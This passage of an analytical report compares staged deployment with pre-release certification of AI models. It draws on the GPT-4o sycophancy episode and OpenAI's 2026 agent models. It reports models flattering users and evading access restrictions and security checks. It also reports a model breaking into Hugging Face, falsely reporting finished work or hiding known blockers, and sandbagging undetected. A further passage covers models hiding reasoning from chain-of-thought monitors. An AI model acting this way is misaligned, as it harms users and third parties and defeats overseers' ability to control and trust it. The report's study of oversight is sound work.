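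Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack. The gradual release limited how many database machines had the change, but any machine that had it could send a bad file to the whole network. Staging limits the harm only if the effects of a change stay within the group that received it.

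Cloudflare had staged its software releases but not its configuration changes. The same gap led to another outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications on its network for about 25 minutes. By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most internal configuration changes in stages, with automatic rollback.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had a reason to skip the stages, since their files helped detect new attacks and customers remain unprotected while an update waits. But a canary lasting a few minutes would probably have caught both faults, because the crashes started quickly.

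### What a canary needs, and what AI misbehaviour lacks

A canary works best when four conditions hold. The failure has to appear before the trial ends, but the one at Azure Front Door appeared later. Engineers need a measure that detects the failure and a way to trace it to the change. A rollback also has to undo most of the damage, but it could not restore the machines that CrowdStrike's file had crashed.

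Most faults that crash a cloud service meet these conditions. For AI models, the answer depends on the kind of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Does it appear quickly? | Can monitors measure it? | Can staff trace it to the release? | Can rollback undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | Yes | Fairly well, from refusals and complaints | Yes, by comparison with the old model | Mostly |
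| Flattering users | Yes, though harm may build up slowly | Poorly, because many users like it | Yes, if someone measures it in both models | Not if users have acted on bad advice |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Yes, but the user may find out much later | Only if someone checks the work | Yes, if reviewers check both models | Depends on what the user did next |
| Deleting files without permission | Perhaps only in unusual circumstances | Yes, if the system logs the agent's actions | Often, from the logs | Only if backups exist |

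Measurement is the biggest difficulty. Gandalf drew on more than 2,000 types of fault that machines recorded automatically, but a person or another model has to read a chatbot's answers to find the false ones. Users' ratings are plentiful but measure whether people liked an answer, which is why a trial on users failed to stop the flattering GPT-4o update described in the next section.

Misbehaviour should often be easier to trace to a new model, because a developer can randomly assign users to the old or new model and compare the results. But a developer can also change an AI product without replacing the model, by rewriting the model's standing instructions or connecting it to a new tool. These changes may bypass the staged release, as CrowdStrike's data files did. A dangerous tendency could also go unseen in the trial and appear only when a customer gives the model access to a payment system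 months later, much as Google's code ran safely until it received the wrong policy.

Restoring an earlier model can be quick if the developer runs it on its own servers, but it does not undo harm already done. Google estimates the harm from a faulty canary by the share of traffic exposed to the fault, but notes that this measures only the service's availability, not incidents such as data leaks. If an AI agent released to 5% of customers publishes one customer's confidential records, the small size of the release does not lessen the harm to that customer.

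### Blaming a release for an older fault

A canary release can also fail because of errors that occurred before it began. Google gives the example of a canary that lasts 30 minutes while the monitor counts errors over the past hour. If an unrelated event caused errors on the canary's machines shortly before the release, the count still includes them, so the new version looks worse than the old one and the system withdraws it. Google recommends counting errors over a period no longer than the canary.

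Azure had a similar problem with an update to its host machines' operating system. Customers' software was failing to start in more than 200 clusters, but Li and colleagues traced the failures to firmware defects. The failures had begun before the update, which is the pattern that term B in Gandalf's formula detects.

Gandalf can still wrongly identify the trigger of a failure as its cause. In one case, an update deleted an important folder without any immediate effect. A customer's later update failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to that second update. CrowdStrike's July file was likewise only the trigger for a fault that had been in the program since February. Withdrawing the file stopped further crashes, but the fault remained until CrowdStrike corrected it.

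AI developers could easily make this mistake, because they tend to examine a new model more closely than an old one. Suppose both models deceive users in one conversation in 10,000. Reviewers read 100,000 conversations with the new model and find about ten cases of deception. If nobody has read the old model's conversations as carefully, the new model looks worse, and the company may go back to the old model, which deceives users just as often.

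A fair comparison requires the same reviewers to check both models. If the new model deceived users twice as often as the old one, reviewers would have to read about 235,000 conversations with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By contrast, an update that makes 20% of a website's requests fail can usually be detected within 15 requests.

A canary release compares the new model with the current one. If both deceive users equally often, the canary finds no difference and lets the new model proceed, however serious the deception is. A fixed limit on deception would catch this, just as a fixed limit on load time would catch a slowdown in both versions of a website, but the developer would first have to decide how much deception is too much.

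## The GPT-4o update that passed both its tests and its trial on users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users heavily. The update had done well in tests before release and in a trial on a small group of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail why neither prevented the release.

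### How OpenAI trained the update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users with unearned agreement or praise. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a Reddit example in which a user proposed a business selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea genius and, according to the title of the post, advised the user to put $30,000 into it. OpenAI also found that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

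OpenAI trains such an update in two steps. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then writes its own answers, which OpenAI rates using several "reward signals", and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows OpenAI's Model Spec and is liked by users. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. If correcting a user's mistake gains an answer one point for accuracy but loses it two for popularity, a model trained with equal weights learns to leave the mistake uncorrected.

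The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory of past conversations, and used more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

### What each check found

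Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and tried a handful on users. Employees called the most successful one HH.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions, on subjects such as maths and coding, and the model's personality | Generally good |
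| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| Trial on users | Ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
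| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the release process did not include one | None |

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's managers chose to rely on the good numbers over these impressions. Willison considers that decision the company's biggest mistake.

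OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

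OpenAI therefore noticed the failure quickly, but only after releasing the update to everyone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They describe harmful conversations over many months, so the April update alone can't explain these cases.

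### Why the trial on users failed

OpenAI's trial was an A/B test, which randomly assigned users to the new or current version and compared the results. Such a test can show that the new version caused a difference, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is an improvement. OpenAI looked at how much users liked the answers and how much they used ChatGPT, and flattery can increase both.

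The users in the trial did encounter the sycophancy, so a longer trial would not have helped, and more users would only have made OpenAI surer of the wrong conclusion. With the right measure, even a small trial might have been enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the old version's answers were sycophantic and 10% of the new version's. Reviewers would need to read only about 435 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

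Later experiments have confirmed that people like sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or less so. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A similar experiment with 804 people and hypothetical conflicts produced the same pattern.

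*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in users' ratings of everyday conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a fantasy of persecution, received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore reveal harms that users recognise, but a deceived user may click thumbs-up.

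These data come only from people who chose to give a rating, and we don't know how the same people would have rated a better answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict people's preferences and to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers by its scores had little effect on how many were harmful. User feedback doesn't necessarily make a model much worse, but it can't be relied on to make it safer.

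Counting how often users return doesn't solve the problem. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) points out that someone may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it didn't. Developers still rely on such measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot whose developers A/B test every update and use engagement as the main sign of success.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. If an update gives better answers about spreadsheets and worse ones to people in distress, the average may still rise because there are more spreadsheet users. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) recommends separate results for each important type of request. It also warns that users change what they ask as they learn what a model does well, so early results may not last.

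The April update was a wrong-requirement failure inside a staged release. OpenAI set popularity as the target, and the update met it.

### Whether certification would have caught it

Expert testers' judgment before release was the only check that detected the problem. A certifier who gave their doubts enough weight could have stopped the update without any new technology.

A formal test could also have stopped the update, but only if someone had decided to test for sycophancy and set a limit that blocked release. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test to enforce this. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests. Even its existing tests for deception mostly tracked progress and did not block releases.

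OpenAI could have avoided this omission. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained on human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over accurate ones. An outside certifier familiar with this work might have demanded a sycophancy test, but one that accepted OpenAI's own list of tests would have approved the update.

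Such a test has to use the product that people use. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared four chatbots in their consumer apps with the same models in the developer interface, which most researchers use. They gave each chatbot 1,000 accounts of personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. They also presented 1,000 other conflicts from both sides, and counted a model as sycophantic if it told both sides they were not to blame. Sycophancy was generally higher in the apps, so tests through the developer interface may understate it. But DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, telling both sides they were not to blame in 43% of conflicts in its app and 82% through the developer interface, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

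Sycophancy is also difficult to define. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found that answers rated as more sycophantic also tended to be more receptive, a quality that helps people talk through disagreements. A strict limit on sycophancy could therefore penalise a model that acknowledges a user's feelings before disagreeing. The test that presents both sides of a conflict avoids much of this problem, because a model that tells each side it did nothing wrong contradicts itself, however politely.

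### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model was an expert's impression. It said it would improve its A/B tests, announce small updates more fully and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback.

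OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) shows that the company kept part of this promise. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying ones. The A/B results are more informative because they come from real use. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, so the model may partly have learned to score well.

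The commercial pressure remained. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, users protested so strongly that the company agreed within days to bring the old model back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

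By 2026 OpenAI was checking its trials on users for harm as well as popularity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulating long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, then checking for bad answers on these subjects in online experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes a case in August where the two methods gave conflicting results. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new model's answers complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the version it would replace. The online experiments showed no increase in bad answers, so OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the difference.

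That decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025. OpenAI looked for the relevant harm in the trial, the simulations were deliberately difficult, and the new model did better than the version in use that May, which had scored 85.2%. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of ChatGPT's traffic, and OpenAI did not report how many the trial included. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how reassuring the result is. The safety sections of both 2026 documents omit a sycophancy score, although OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally.

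### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has listed

A sycophancy test will not catch other bad habits, such as the harmless one described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed stray references to goblins asked colleagues to count them. Use of the word had risen by 175%. Months later OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. By then the habit had spread to other responses and GPT-5.5 had begun training. No certifier would have thought to test for goblins, or for "calculator hacking", a more deceptive habit that a later section describes.

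OpenAI has tried to find such faults from the way users react. Its method, described in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), doesn't require staff to specify the faults in advance. AI judges search past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence. AI models group the cases by theme so that staff can see which problems recur.

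In one case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do. The user waited for hours before it admitted this. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete some data from a spreadsheet. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, and the user ran it and reported losing all the data. Sheahan notes that this fault would have been hard to detect without the user's reaction, which came only after the loss.

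Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec. The judges also detected known differences between models, such as that GPT-5 has a cooler tone and makes fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. More capable judges did better. GPT-5 found more of the real problems than OpenAI's older models o1 and o3, with a better balance between missed problems and false alarms. But problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of alarms would be false in normal use.

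Reviewing conversations that are twice as likely to contain a violation saves reviewers time, but most violations may still be in the others. If users' moods worsen in 5% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would contain only about 10% of all violations, and even a perfect judge that examined only these conversations would miss the other 90%.

Some discoveries also depend on luck. In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT to polish a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges examined the conversation only because they mistook the message's distressed tone for the user's own distress, so they might have missed a scam written more calmly.

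The method is weakest against the fault that made OpenAI withdraw the April update. Sheahan reports that judges sometimes found problems that users seemed not to notice, but the search starts with users who become unhappy. A user who is told that a terrible business idea is genius will probably leave happy. To find that kind of failure, reviewers also have to examine conversations that users enjoyed.

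## Two OpenAI models of 2026: one stopped in limited use, one before release

The GPT-4o update could give bad advice but could not act on it. By 2026 OpenAI's models were working as agents for hours at a time, with access to files, accounts and other computers. That year the company paused one model after its own staff had started using it, and cancelled another shortly before its planned release.

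### A model that kept trying

OpenAI trained the first model to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026 the company announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that when the company began using the model internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring, the model took unauthorised actions of a kind that tests before deployment had not revealed.

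When earlier models met a restriction, they usually gave up and went back to the user. This one often looked for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI had it work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions asked entrants to submit their results on a public website, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that kept it off the internet, and then published its entry.

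In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to obtain their private solutions. A security check blocked the first attempt, so the model found a way around it. The model was open about this in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

OpenAI suggests that tests designed for shorter tasks may miss such behaviour. If a failure takes an hour to develop, a half-hour test can't reveal it, however many times testers run it. A measure of such a model's exposure should therefore include the length of each task as well as the number of tasks. Failures in long tasks are also harder to recognise, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

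The contest entry was an evaluation, but it measured the model's research ability, not its conduct. OpenAI learned about the misbehaviour by watching the model do realistic work.

Staged deployment caught these failures. OpenAI traced them, paused the model, and reported no serious harm. But OpenAI could not undo the publication. It closed the contest entry quickly, yet other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little damage because it revealed a useful training technique. If the model had published customers' data, limiting it to a few users inside OpenAI would not have protected those customers, because an agent can affect people who have never used it.

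### The repairs and the replay

After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, something its models had been bad at. A new monitor reviewed the whole session instead of one action at a time. If it detected signs that the model was crossing a boundary, it could pause the session and alert the user, who then decided whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

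OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in several weeks of renewed use.

The replay is weak evidence, partly because OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, and a small set would leave a lot of uncertainty. For example, if the replay had contained 20 serious actions and the monitor had caught them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such actions (a 95% upper bound).

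OpenAI also notes in a footnote that the model did not necessarily repeat its misbehaviour in the reconstruction, partly because its behaviour is random and partly because the company could not recreate each situation exactly. When the model behaved well the second time, the monitor had nothing to detect. OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so the replay could show that they worked on known problems, but a new problem would be a harder test.

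Finally, OpenAI was judging its own work, including how severe the missed actions were. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. Neither caused harm, but an outside assessor might have rated them by what could have happened.

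OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it, aiming to interrupt users less without weakening the safeguards. Without published figures on false alarms and missed actions, outsiders can't tell whether it has succeeded.

### GPT-6 Astra: a delay based on capability

In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a different model, GPT-6 Astra, although nobody had caught it misbehaving. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that after internal tests the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI uses that term for a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. It also paused internal work on the model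 wherever that work did not meet stricter security standards.

This decision depended on what the model could do, not on what it tended to do. A capability is easier to establish than good conduct, because one successful break-in proves that a model can break into a system, while 1,000 well-behaved runs don't prove that it never will. OpenAI also counted uncertainty against the model, so it didn't have to wait for an attack. That makes a capability test useful against rare or irreversible failures.

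Such a test assumes that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform when testers told it to, without alerting monitors designed to detect this. That result makes a low capability score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra would underperform unprompted.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, having concluded that the model did reach the critical level. Release depended on better protection rather than reduced capability. OpenAI had isolated the model more strictly and begun monitoring all its use of software tools, with staff on call to stop it. It had also begun requiring a set of conduct tests before internal use, followed by a restricted period before most employees could use the model as a coding agent.

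The public release was also staged. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited number of organisations received the model first, and paying users were to follow over the next few days. OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced cyber functions only to a group of testers at first. A few days is too short to reveal most rare or delayed failures.

OpenAI also compared Astra's behaviour with that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three tests in the table ran at the highest reasoning setting and without the public product's safeguards. The fourth used the default user instructions, which tell the model when to ask for approval.

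| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has refused a command | Retrying the command or getting round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a barrier, such as denied access | Looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise, with an easier target planted outside the task | Attacking the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
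| Office work with ambiguous instructions | An unwanted result, such as an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These figures show a large improvement between the two models and set a standard for the next one. They do not measure how often either model misbehaves in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult situations.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled before release

The next model did not meet that standard. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that observers had expected a major improvement, particularly in working without human help.

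Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a statement to CNN (Egypt Independent, *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’*, 2026). She said the new model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to stop before it had done the work, but was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of both. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back.

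Jain described a trade-off between the two goals. For example, the persistence that helped the long-running model solve a famous problem also led it to evade restrictions. A model that stops at every obstacle is safe but not much use. If a developer measures only how much work a model finishes, training may favour one that ignores limits.

Tests before release are well suited to catching this sort of failure if it happens often enough. GPT-6 Astra produced an unwanted result in 3% of the office tasks. If its successor had doubled that rate, about 750 tasks with each model would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer can run that many tasks without involving customers.

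The size of the difference is unknown. The press reports of OpenAI's decision include no scores, pass mark, examples or explanation of how OpenAI designed the tests. They also do not establish whether employees had already used the model for real work, where the misbehaviour might first have appeared. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site presents evaluations of models that the company has deployed, so a cancelled model has no obvious place on it, even though other developers might learn more from its results than from those of a model that passed.

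In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, experts welcomed the decision but wanted more than a company's own assurances. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called for independent oversight and noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope" and "authorisation". Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable, government-led rules. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. His research suggests that testing agents one at a time may not be enough, because groups can behave in ways that no single agent does.

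### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1. According to the summary of OpenAI's results in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of conduct, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives this problem its own section, called "Blocker Deception".

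Poor reporting was also one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than the cancelled model and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had refused to accept in September. Nobody outside the company can tell which without the scores for GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz is pessimistic even about the similar results. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he thinks an unchanged score means that developers are losing ground.

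Outside testers found one fault in GPT-6.2 in time for OpenAI to correct it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how its testers received the model three weeks before release and switched off one layer of its biological safeguards. With that layer off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused in the same test. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Versions with all the safeguards on had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup that would have mattered only if another layer failed. A trial on ordinary users would probably not have revealed it.

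### Do failures in use become tests that stop the next model?

The long-running model and GPT-6.1 Astra suggest how staged deployment and pre-release certification could support each other. A developer can turn a failure found in limited use into a test, then use that test to stop a later model before release, much as accident findings shape later aviation standards.

OpenAI has certainly taken the first two steps. It reports that when it improved its models' results on tests built from incidents, the models also behaved more safely in use, though it gives no figures. The test with the planted target also grew out of an incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026: its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Hard hacking exercises had been central to that incident, so OpenAI then built the test from the hardest problems in the same set and added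 a target that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra had passed the test by early September.

OpenAI reports that it did not build training exercises with planted targets to prepare Astra for this test, although its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra's perfect score of zero is therefore some evidence that it had learned to avoid unauthorised actions beyond the tasks it was trained on. But the test covers only two planted services, and OpenAI cautions that the score does not show that the model would respect every boundary.

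A separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which OpenAI describes in the same document, shows how much that caution matters. AISI based the test on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

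Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour. Even so, a model that never attacked the planted target in a test based on one incident did attack targets in a test based on similar incidents at other companies. A developer that tests only for its own past failures may miss those that other companies have already found.

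The public evidence does not establish that GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests built from incidents. The model failed on scope and reporting, and the long-running model had also exceeded its scope. OpenAI had tests built from incidents by then, and it was still using the planted target in October, when its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed that test among those for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. But the published accounts do not identify the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and OpenAI may have devised them without any incident in mind. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish each test's origin alongside the model's score.

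Even if an incident did lead to the test that stopped GPT-6.1, learning this way means that somebody has to suffer the first failure. That was acceptable for a contest entry, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a trial. Barez also warns that if a developer trains a model to do better on the tests it failed, the scores may improve while the cause remains. A developer can guard against this by training on some incidents and reserving others for tests.

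### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the nearest thing to an industry-wide count of the failures each regime has found. It lists 44 incidents in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR started the list for a report on risks in February and March 2026 and has kept adding to it.

| Origin | Incidents | How METR found them |
|---|---|---|
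| METR's own evaluations of what models can do | 18 | It picked the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating |
| Public documents, mostly describing real use | 24 | An AI agent searched for cases described in enough detail |
| AI companies | 2 | Companies in the assessment shared them anonymously |

The list's 24 cases from real use and 18 from testing cannot be used to compare detection rates. METR left out most of the cheating in its evaluations. Including every case would have raised the number from evaluations to more than 100. METR also excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which are among the main tools of pre-release certification. The list does not record how many tasks the agents performed in tests or in use, so nobody can calculate a rate for either.

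The number of public incidents also depends on which companies publish. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. A company that published nothing would have no incidents in this count. METR warns that there could be much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report.

The list is more useful as a description of what agents do. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. However, an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list.

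### Monitoring is becoming harder

Much of that monitoring relies on a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The long-running model was easy to catch this way because it wrote down that it was evading a security check. Newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and that Astra had more control over what it wrote. In one evaluation, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, which occasionally let it escape notice. Astra could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning.

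In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to ordinary progress in AI. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give the model more control over the reasoning it does write.

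A lower detection rate would directly make staged deployment less effective. In the earlier example, a failure occurred once in 10 million conversations and monitors noticed 30% of cases. If they noticed only 10%, the developer would need three times as many conversations, about 300 million, for the same chance of noticing the failure. On average, the failure would have happened ten times by the time anyone noticed it.

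Some misbehaviour will remain visible whatever a model writes. OpenAI expects that monitors could recognise many highly destructive actions from the actions alone, and an attack on a planted target is just as easy to see in a test before release. It is much harder to tell whether a model's poor work is deliberate or the best it can do. This affects certification too, because a model that deliberately does badly on a capability test could pass a gate like the one that delayed GPT-6 Astra.

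## Testing a model on real conversations before release

Developers mostly test an unreleased model on prompts that somebody wrote or selected, such as the tests OpenAI builds from past incidents. A trial on real users shows more accurately how the model will behave, but it exposes those users to whatever goes wrong. OpenAI has developed an intermediate method, in which the new model writes the next reply in conversations that people had with an older model, and no user sees the new reply.

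### The gap between tests and use

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the real world. Part of the gap exists because people use general-purpose models in so many ways that testers can't anticipate every failure. Even a small change of wording can change how a model responds. Researchers have got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

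Test prompts are also often more hostile or difficult than ordinary ones, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in normal use. Good scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can also mislead. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the gap between laboratory tests and real behaviour as a persistent problem.

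### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, widens the gap between how it behaves in tests and how it behaves with users. The model may behave better in a test, or it may behave worse because it assumes its actions will have no consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. The models' AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis models, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models in the study.

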